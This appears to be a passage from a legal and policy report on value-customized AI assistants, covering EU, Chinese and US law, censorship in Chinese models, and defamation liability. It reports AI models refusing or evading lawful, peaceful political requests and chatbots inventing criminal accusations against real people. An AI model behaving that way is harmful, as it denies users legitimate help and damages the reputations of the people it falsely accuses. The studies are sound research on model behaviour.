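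The draft guidelines support that reading more than the Act does. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and a missing safeguard is only indirect evidence of what a company intended. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject its view. Still, an assistant whose "socialist" setting names a party to vote for does much the same thing as a voting advice tool. A vendor that wants to stay out of the high-risk category should have every setting decline to name a party, at least until the Commission adopts its final guidelines. European Partnership for Democracy expects that by the end of 2026.

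The state-values assistant does not become high-risk just because a government dictated its values. Its provider has the same Article 50 duties as any other provider, plus the duties for models if it also developed the model. The assistant would become high-risk if the government had it promote a friendly party before a European election. Omitting a massacre from a history answer deceives users, but to show that such hidden censorship violates Article 5's ban on deceptive techniques, a regulator would also have to prove a distorted decision and significant harm.

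### Why the choice of an assistant reveals belief

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organizations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. A typed confession reveals belief, but it is less clear whether a customer record reading "Lutheran assistant, monthly plan" does too.

The main case on inferred data is C-184/20, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers can often deduce sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 covers data from which someone can infer sensitive information.

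The court has left vendors little room to argue that a subscription doesn't reveal a person's beliefs, even though subscribers may include students, journalists and people whose spouses hold those beliefs. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted sensitive data. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers may buy medicine for other people.

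The church assistant's subscription records and voters' accounts with the party assistant are therefore very probably belief data. A saved setting on the adjustable assistant probably is too, although some users will choose "conservative" only to see the other side's arguments. The court has not ruled on chatbots. It might decide that a single question about baptism is not belief data, since otherwise nearly any conversation would count as sensitive.

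### The exception for churches and parties

Non-profit bodies with a religious, philosophical or political aim may process data about people's beliefs without consent in the course of their legitimate activities, provided they have appropriate safeguards. The data must concern only members, former members or people in regular contact with the body, and the body may not disclose the data to outsiders without consent.

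A parish can rely on this exception when it offers the church assistant to its parishioners. The vendor cannot claim the exception because it sells software for profit. The vendor can handle the data on the parish's behalf if a contract limits it to the parish's instructions, but it may not use the conversations to improve a product for other customers. If a family buys directly from the vendor, no parish is involved and the vendor normally needs the family's explicit consent.

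A party can use the exception for its members but not for a voter who tries the assistant once. The GDPR's recitals accept that parties may need to compile data on people's political opinions during elections, but doing so requires a basis in law and suitable safeguards, so a party should check its national rules first.

Religious bodies remain responsible for the data they handle under this exception. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland could be jointly responsible with its members for notes they made about people they visited while preaching, even if the community never saw the notes. A parish that organizes its volunteers to enter visitors' religious views into an assistant could be responsible in the same way.

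### What explicit consent must cover

Buying a product with "Lutheran" in its name is not explicit consent. The user must expressly agree to a particular use of belief data, after learning who will use it and why. A vendor could put this next to an unticked box:

"I agree that Lutheran Helper may store my choice of assistant and my conversations, which may reveal my religious beliefs, to answer my questions."

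This sentence does not allow the vendor to train a model on the conversations. Training is a separate purpose that needs its own consent box, and the vendor should not refuse service to someone who leaves that box empty. The vendor must also tell users if it sends their messages to a model developer, and it needs a lawful basis for transferring those messages outside the EU. Users must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. If a vendor relies on consent to offer its assistant directly to children, a parent must approve for those under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13.

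A vendor can avoid some of these problems by collecting less data. It could store the chosen standpoint only on the user's phone and remove names before sending questions to the model developer. The messages may still identify someone, for example if a user mentions a pastor and a village.

These rules complicate tests for discrimination, because a vendor that wants to know whether Muslim users get worse answers may need to know which users are Muslim. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends permission to process such data for detecting and correcting bias to providers and deployers of ordinary AI systems. The permission applies only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. Many vendors can avoid the problem by testing with invented users who have different names. A separate bill to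 amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### A fine for a small vendor

Suppose the vendor of the church assistant has 12 employees and a worldwide turnover of €2 million a year. It fails to tell users that they are talking to AI. For breaches of Article 50, the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover. Large companies face whichever amount is higher, but small and medium-sized ones face whichever is lower:

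3% × €2 million = €60,000

The vendor's maximum fine for the missing notice is therefore €60,000. For illegal manipulation under Article 5, the maximum would be 7% of turnover, or €140,000. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million for the same missing notice. A political party might not benefit from the lower limit, because the rule covers small enterprises and a party does not usually run a business.

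The GDPR has no such rule for small companies. If the same vendor stored users' beliefs without a valid exception, the maximum would be €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Four percent of its turnover is only €80,000, so the legal maximum is €20 million. A regulator must keep the fine proportionate and would never come close to that for a company of this size. Still, the vendor has more to fear from a careless customer database than from a missing AI notice. (Fines do not compensate injured users, who would have to rely on other law, such as the revised Product Liability Directive.)

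### When the Digital Services Act applies

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that transmit or store other people's content, or help users find it. An assistant that only composes its own answers does not clearly do any of these things. But the DSA can apply if the assistant is part of a social network or works as a search engine.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026), it was the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it can search the web to answer a prompt. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

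OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess the risks its service creates, including risks to elections and fundamental rights, take measures against them, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. If ChatGPT's summaries of election news consistently favored one party, OpenAI would have to consider that in its assessment. The DSA would not make the slant itself illegal, and any countermeasure would have to respect free expression. OpenAI might also argue that answers written without a web search fall outside the designation.

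An adjustable assistant with web search and enough users would be in the same position as ChatGPT. The church assistant would not count as a search engine if it searched only its own collection of church documents, because the DSA's definition requires a service that can in principle search all websites. The DSA can still affect small vendors through app stores. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google through the DSA's procedure for illegal content, because the app sent users' data to China unlawfully.

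The DSA can apply to an assistant through the social network it is built into, as the Grok case shows. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, which had built Grok into its platform, after users generated sexualized images of real people, including children, with Grok. On December 3, Vergnolle (2026) described the case as a continuing test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had published. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could not avoid assessing a politically slanted chatbot by treating it as a separate product.

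The Commission does not appear to have opened DSA proceedings specifically over Grok's political answers. Poland's digital affairs minister said in July 2025 that the government would report Grok to the Commission for insulting Polish politicians. Paris prosecutors later began examining posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust, as part of a criminal investigation under French law. The Commission is examining X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, which could affect political debate, but this concerns how X ranks users' posts rather than the chatbot's answers.

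X's €120 million fine under the DSA in December 2025 concerned matters such as the design of its blue checkmarks, and was not about Grok either. X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A case over a chatbot's opinions would probably provoke even stronger objections from Washington, and it would be harder for the Commission to prove than one over sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal.

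## Values required by the state

The EU tells vendors what to disclose and which practices to avoid, but mostly lets them choose their assistants' standpoints. China requires assistants offered to the public to uphold values set by the state, so these assistants are the clearest real example of the state-values assistant.

### Four kinds of state influence

Governments can influence assistants' answers in at least four ways:

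1. Requiring values: every assistant offered to the public must uphold an official set of values, as in China.
2. Forbidding answers: vendors may choose their own standpoint, but their assistants may not give certain answers. Germany, for example, punishes public denial of the Holocaust.
3. Buying selectively: the government buys only models that meet its standard, as US agencies must under Executive Order 14319.
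4. Funding a national model: the state pays for an assistant that reflects its culture or religion, but people may use others. Qatar has done this with a model called Fanar.

American law treats requirements, bans, government purchases and government funding very differently. A general requirement would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, and a ban would survive only if it covered a narrow category such as defamation. The government has more freedom when it buys products. It may also fund a model that expresses its own opinions, but may not use it to impose a religion. European human rights law allows more bans, if they are proportionate.

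The moral difference is mostly whether people who disagree can use something else. An American who dislikes the federal government's chosen model can use another one at home, and a Qatari can ignore Fanar. A Chinese user who wants an assistant that argues for multi-party elections has no lawful public option. A state-funded model also comes close to being a requirement if the state blocks its competitors, and China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

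### China's 2023 measures

The basic rule is Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. It requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, among other things. The Communist Party officially lists twelve core socialist values, including democracy, freedom and patriotism. A vendor could not cite "democracy" to defend an assistant that campaigned for competitive elections, because Article 4 also protects the existing system.

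The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those that foreign companies provide from abroad. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as practically any general chatbot could, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. Pan and Xu describe the filing process as government approval and count 238 services that completed it in 2024. CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, puts the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

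The company, not a government official, decides what its model may answer about subjects such as Taiwan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) monitors the company and can fine it or shut it down. A forbidden answer can therefore harm the company much more than an unnecessary refusal, which gives it a reason to be stricter than the text of the law.

### The standard that tests for required values

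A national standards committee, TC260, turned the measures into a practical test in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024), also called TC260-003, was the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but regulators use it in the filing process, so a company that ignored it would be taking a large risk. Some of the companies subject to the test helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

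The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, and "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, including discrimination based on belief. The others range from stolen trade secrets to unreliable medical answers.

Each provider builds its own banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw random samples:

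| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Refusal of questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model must answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first test leaves room for many bad answers on politics. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank with that minimum would contain about 200 of them. The test allows 100 bad answers in total, so a model could fail about half of its core-values questions and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, because a model may answer at most 15 of 300 forbidden questions. Article 4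 itself has no 10% allowance, and Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC audits focus strongly on politically sensitive questions.

The third test prevents a company from making its model refuse every political question. The questions a model must answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 on each topic. The model must therefore answer a user who asks how the people's congresses work. An answer praising the congresses would pass, but one calling them a rubber stamp would presumably count as harming the national image. Together, the tests require the model to refuse some questions and give acceptable answers to others.

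The standard also covers training data. Before using a source of text, the provider must check a sample, and it must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Foreign text is allowed only in a reasonable mix with domestic text. China issued a separate standard for training data in April 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a draft titled *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. According to its translators, the draft defined safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

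### Enforcement and new rules in 2025 and 2026

From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and that two other firms improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

A 2026 campaign was bigger but seems to have been less political. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The makers of four leading chatbots, including Doubao and Qwen, also tightened their review of training data and answers. It is unclear from these totals how much political speech the authorities removed, since "false information"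 can include a fake celebrity video or an unwelcome report about a protest.

China's rules for AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The training data must comply with core socialist values, and the service may not conduct "illegal religious activities". Fines are modest, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The rules exclude assistants that only answer factual questions, so they probably would not cover an app that explains Buddhist terms. They would cover an AI monk that comforted the same user every evening.

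Religious assistants also face restrictions on online religious content in China. A code of conduct issued in September 2025 allows clergy to preach online only through licensed platforms run by recognized religious bodies, according to *Nation issues online conduct rules for clergy* (Li, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. Under the code's article on AI, clergy "must not use AI technology to preach, produce, publish, or disseminate illegal information", as translated in *Holy Firewalls* (Zhu, 2025), published by the religious freedom magazine Bitter Winter. Zhu reads this as a ban on all AI-made religious content, but it could also mean only that clergy may not use AI for illegal preaching. The code applies to clergy, not software companies. A vendor selling the church assistant in China would instead be subject to rules from 2022, which require a license for online religious information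 and bar foreign organizations from providing it.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five foreign ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the foreign models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

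Chinese training text cannot fully explain these differences. When Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English, the gap between Chinese and foreign models remained much larger than the gap between languages. Weak technology cannot fully explain the gap between models either, because it shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with the law causing the differences, but one older model with academic origins is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish cause.

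A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The model Kimi, for instance, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution cannot explain this difference. American models showed a smaller difference, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

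Liu and colleagues also varied the political activity. Older research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed attempts to organize people. The models followed part of this pattern. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of the government and 41.7% of requests merely to criticize it, which is still a high rate. Three of the four models could correctly label such criticism as non-mobilizing about 95% of the time, so mistaking it for organizing does not explain why they refused it.

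Refusal rates alone can be misleading. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 23% of Chinese answers avoided the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% of English answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a test with 32 political questions in which human reviewers found Communist Party framing in 94% of Qwen's Chinese answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese.

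The choice of questions matters just as much. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused only 2.5% of English and 2.7% of Chinese prompts on a broad set of social topics, with refusals concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China. A user who asks about recipes and tax forms might never notice these refusals, but they can also occur unexpectedly. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

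### What remains when a model leaves China

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone abroad can download and run them. Doing so avoids any filter on the company's servers but doesn't remove what the model learned in training. *R1dacted* (2025) examined DeepSeek's R1 with more than 10,000 prompts that the model censored, and found that the censorship was in the model itself. Some of it carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that R1's restrictions also persist across languages.

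Retraining can remove much of this censorship. The American company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 in February 2025, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes versions that refuse less and keep their reasoning ability after fine-tuning on factual answers to suppressed questions. The paper describes R1's censorship as "substantial but partly editable". But a buyer has to know about the censorship to remove it. A German software firm that puts a Chinese model into a school history app could unintentionally pass on the model's omissions.

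Chinese models differ in how they behave, and Chinese law does not explain every gap in a model's answers about China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), ten of nineteen models treated factual claims critical of China much like other political claims. Models that China does not regulate can also pick up its official views, because their Chinese training text includes state media. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports for Fortune that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, stayed closer to the Chinese government's position when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English. This slant is not value customization, since OpenAI and Anthropic presumably did not intend it.

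### Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Russia

Vietnam has gone furthest of these four towards a general legal requirement. Its AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, lists "compliance with Vietnamese ethical standards and cultural values" among the fundamental principles for all AI activities, according to the text published by Việt Nam News. Conventus Law adds that the law creates a national ethical framework for AI. The law is binding, but the principle has no question bank or pass mark, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that vague parts of the law await clarification from the government. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, so it is still unclear whether regulators will test assistants' answers against the principle or treat it only as introductory language.

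In Saudi Arabia, Humain, a company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and advertised its grasp of Islamic culture and values. Other companies are not obliged to do the same, but a 2007 cybercrime law punishes online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals with up to five years in prison. A vendor may therefore offer an assistant without any religious standpoint, but could face prosecution if the assistant attacked Islam.

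Qatar's Fanar was developed at a state-backed university and launched in December 2024. When users ask religious questions, it searches a collection of Islamic texts. Its method is similar to Magisterium AI's, but a state funds Fanar.

A 2022 Russian presidential decree commits the government to protecting "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The decree is a policy for state bodies and sets no standard for chatbots. A separate law from the same year applies to companies and bans "propaganda" of "non-traditional sexual relations". An assistant that speaks favorably of same-sex marriage could violate it.

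### Arguments for required values

The best argument for mandates starts from self-government. Somebody has to decide how an assistant answers questions about family, religion and history, and a nation may reasonably object if a few executives in California decide for it. Democracies already write some moral judgments into law, as Germany did when it banned Holocaust denial. China has difficulty making this argument because self-government requires a public that can choose its values and later change its mind. Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, and the required values keep assistants from arguing that citizens should have that power. An elected parliament could make the argument much more credibly, though it too should worry about a rule that makes it harder for a future majority to replace the current one.

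Defenders of required values also appeal to cultural survival. If most training text is American, an assistant may treat American assumptions about aging parents or arranged marriage as common sense, and young people may gradually absorb them. This worry is especially serious for small languages. But a state can respond by paying for a national model or publishing good training text. It could also set a quota, as France does by requiring radio stations to play a minimum share of French-language songs. Such a quota adds local material without forbidding anyone to disagree with it. Defenders might answer that a subsidized model would lose to better foreign products, which may be true, but that would suggest people prefer the foreign products.

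Evidence supports the complaint that foreign companies bring their own values. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages with questions about political figures. They found refusals or selective omissions everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Still, a user who dislikes one company's omissions can try another, while a mandate applies to every company. This argument is weaker in a small country where two foreign firms share the whole market, so the government there has a good case for encouraging competitors.

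### Arguments against them

The obvious harm is to dissenters, who lose a tool that everyone else can use to draft a letter or plan a meeting. The requests in Liu and colleagues' experiment were lawful and peaceful, and the models often refused to help even the government's supporters, so these refusals are hard to justify as a way to prevent unrest. Liu and colleagues also argue that rulers lose some useful information when models refuse to help people write complaints. Authoritarian governments tolerate some criticism because they learn from it about corrupt officials and failed policies.

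Members of minority faiths have a particular reason to object. The Chinese standard nominally protects them by treating discrimination based on belief as a risk. But the state also wants religions to adapt to socialist society, and Protestants in an unregistered house church could hardly expect an assistant to describe their worship as they would. A government can fairly cite religious fraud, such as the case Li mentions of two people in Sichuan who dressed as monks and took money for online blessings. But ordinary fraud law can deal with such cases without an official position on Buddhism.

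Mandated values also make mistakes harder to correct. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19. The police eventually withdrew the reprimand. An assistant required to avoid "false and harmful information" would probably have repeated the official denial. The standard requires a channel for user complaints, which may help correct a wrong date but is much less useful when the error is the government's own position. Private companies can also persist in errors, but their competitors are free to publish the right answer.

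On balance, the arguments for mandates support funding, quotas and perhaps a few narrow bans, but they do not seem strong enough to justify requiring one set of values for every assistant.

### Whether neutrality is also a required value

A Chinese official might answer that Western governments also require values and call them neutrality. This is partly right. Presenting arguments for and against the existence of God with equal care takes a position on how people should approach the question, and many believers reject that position. Choosing which opinions count as the two sides also requires a moral judgment. In their dispute, xAI and Colorado both claimed to be defending fair or truthful answers, which suggests that appeals to neutrality do little to settle such disagreements.

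Neutrality is still a less demanding value than loyalty to a party, because a neutral assistant will give a user the best argument against the government, and even the best argument against neutrality. How widely the duty applies matters more. Requiring neutrality only of assistants for civil servants does not affect other products, but a law requiring it of all assistants would abolish the party assistant and the church assistant, and would count as a state-required standpoint. Such a law would do less damage than China's rule, since each answer would still include arguments from all sides, but Lutherans could no longer buy an assistant that simply taught their faith.

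### One adjustable assistant in three markets

Suppose an American vendor sells an assistant with five settings: neutral, social democratic, libertarian, Catholic and Buddhist. The vendor wants to offer the product in China, the EU and the United States.

| Setting | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Only with official positions on protected subjects | Lawful | Lawful, and the likeliest to suit federal buyers |
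| Social democratic, libertarian | May explain the ideas, but not argue for a change of system | Lawful; naming a party to vote for may make the assistant high-risk | Lawful |
| Catholic, Buddhist | Closed to a foreign vendor | Lawful, with explicit consent to store the choice | Lawful |

In China even the neutral setting has to change. Balanced arguments for and against Taiwan's independence would be a model answer in Berlin and a threat to national unity in Beijing. The vendor would also need to file the service, probably through a Chinese partner. Suppose its test results look like this:

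- 930 of 1,000 sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks, or 93%.
- The model refuses 288 of 300 forbidden questions, or 96%.
- It also refuses 24 of 300 questions that it must answer, or 8%.

The model passes the first two tests but fails the third, where the limit is 5%. To pass, it has to answer at least nine more of that test's questions, and the safest way to do that is to train it on official accounts of Chinese history and politics.

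Selling the same model everywhere would be a mistake for the vendor. The European version could leave out material facts about Tiananmen, and an American advertisement promising "balanced answers" could become deceptive. A federal agency may also ask what the vendor changed to satisfy a foreign government. Keeping one model and adding a filter for China would not work either, because the standard applies the 90% mark to the model's output before any further processing. A special system prompt might be enough, but the standard is unclear on this.

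The vendor should therefore keep a separate model for China and train the others from a copy that was never trained to meet China's requirements. If it starts from a Chinese open-weight model instead, it should test the European and American versions in both Chinese and English, since a model that answers freely in one language may refuse in the other.

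## Who pays when an assistant causes harm

Most of the laws described so far let a regulator fine a vendor or order it to change its product. An injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue. Four kinds of claim cover most situations:

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | How value customization can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false factual statement about them reached someone else, the defendant was at fault, and their reputation suffered | A system prompt may show a motive for attacking them |
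| Negligence | The defendant had a duty to take care, failed to, and so caused the harm | The vendor knows its users' beliefs, so it can foresee how they may act on an answer |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | One more line in the system prompt may have been a safer design |
| Breach of contract | The defendant broke a binding promise and the claimant lost by it | Promises about doctrine or review may become terms of the contract |

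### False statements about real people

American defamation cases often depend on fault. A private person generally has to prove negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal document, and it falsely connected the radio host Mark Walters with embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the journalist had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before and had seen several warnings about errors, so a reasonable reader in that position could not have taken the output as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

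Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, did better when he sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false statement that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled that August on undisclosed terms, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement may therefore have influenced Meta's assistant more than damages would have.

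Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. Google does not claim the statements are true. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). At this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling is little indication of who will win.

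Two of Starbuck's allegations bear on intent. He says he sent Google's legal department two written complaints before any of the 22 statements appeared. He also says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted the supposed admission for now because nobody has yet examined how the system works. The supposed admission is poor evidence, as is any chatbot's account of its own instructions, and a training instruction from Google's files would be far better.

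Even an instruction to criticize conservatives would not prove actual malice by itself. Courts accept motive as circumstantial evidence, but Starbuck must eventually show that the people at Google responsible for the statements knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. The same distinction applies to the vendor of the party's assistant. An instruction to "attack Lopez's record" is ordinary politics, but an instruction to "tell voters Lopez took bribes" is strong evidence of actual malice if the party knows she did not.

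James Keene's case shows why a disclaimer may not protect a vendor. Keene, a former prison informant for the FBI, sued Google over AI summaries above its search results that described him as serving a life sentence, in one summary for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois let most of the claim go forward. The court distinguished *Walters* because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts and has not asked a chatbot to write anything. It left the factual dispute over whether users saw a disclaimer for later.

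Keene's amended complaint, filed October 14, alleges that the false summaries continued into late September despite three complaints to Google in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). By the reasoning in his case, a small warning would help a church assistant less than it helped OpenAI in *Walters* if the assistant were advertised as a source parishioners can trust.

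Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had canceled contracts because Google searches indicated that it had settled a deceptive sales case with the state attorney general. No such case existed. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that the company alleges none of the sites Google linked to mentioned such a settlement. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will need to prove only negligence. Google moved the case to federal court in 2025, and there appears to have been no ruling on the merits since.

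When Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in techyes.pages.dev's *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now*. UTS (2026) reports that a German court, the Munich Regional Court, temporarily barred Google from linking two publishers to scams in its AI summaries. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they organized material in a way no single source did. Google plans to appeal.

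Statements of doctrine and opinion still carry much less risk of liability than factual accusations. A church assistant that calls a named pastor's teaching heresy has not defamed the pastor, because no court will decide whether the teaching is heretical. But the church's doctrine is no defense if the assistant says the pastor stole from the collection plate.

### Section 230 and the myth of required neutrality

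Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook.

The law does not require a company to be politically neutral to keep this protection, though many people believe it does. Congress passed it partly in response to a 1995 ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and one aim was to let services remove material without taking on that risk. In the statute's introductory findings, Congress praised the internet as a forum for diverse political discourse, which may have encouraged the confusion. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed making large platforms prove their neutrality to keep the protection. Congress did not pass the bill, which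 would have been largely unnecessary if the law already required neutrality.

A vendor would have difficulty invoking Section 230 because its assistant generates its own sentences, and the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Gorsuch suggested much the same during a Supreme Court argument in 2023.

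Customizing an assistant's values weakens the vendor's legal position. Henderson warned in the Stanford HAI article that the more a company shapes a model's output to its own preferences, the less likely it is to keep the immunity. The vendor of a church assistant has a plausible claim to protection when the assistant quotes someone else's published sermon word for word, but hardly any when it follows the instruction "encourage members to rely on prayer" and writes its own advice.

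A company may also struggle to use Section 230 and the First Amendment together as defenses. In 2024, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression. A vendor that calls its assistant's answers its own speech risks the same ruling.

*Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that as of April 2026 no court had really tested how Section 230 applies to AI-generated text. OpenAI could have raised Section 230 in *Walters* but relied on ordinary defamation law. Tran suggests that companies avoid the question because they could lose both shields if a court ruled against them. But OpenAI had an easier way to win, so its decision to leave out Section 230 is not strong evidence that it expected to lose on it.

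### Negligence and trust in a shared belief

Under negligence law, a vendor has to guard against harms it could foresee. A vendor that sells an assistant to devout families can foresee questions such as "Is taking antidepressants a lack of faith?" A company selling a spreadsheet assistant has much less reason to prepare for them.

Shared belief may also lead people to rely on bad advice. Someone who would check a general chatbot's medical answer might not check one that seems to come from their church. That trust helps the user show that the harm was foreseeable and that relying on the answer was reasonable, especially if the vendor's advertising appealed to it. It does not automatically give the vendor the legal duties of a doctor or pastor. Supporters of a party may trust its assistant too, but bad advice about taxes rarely causes physical injury, and courts are much more cautious about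 negligence claims for purely financial loss.

In the lawsuits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument helps a vendor less if its assistant tells a sick user to stop treatment, because no criminal act comes between the advice and the injury. A 2026 California law also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

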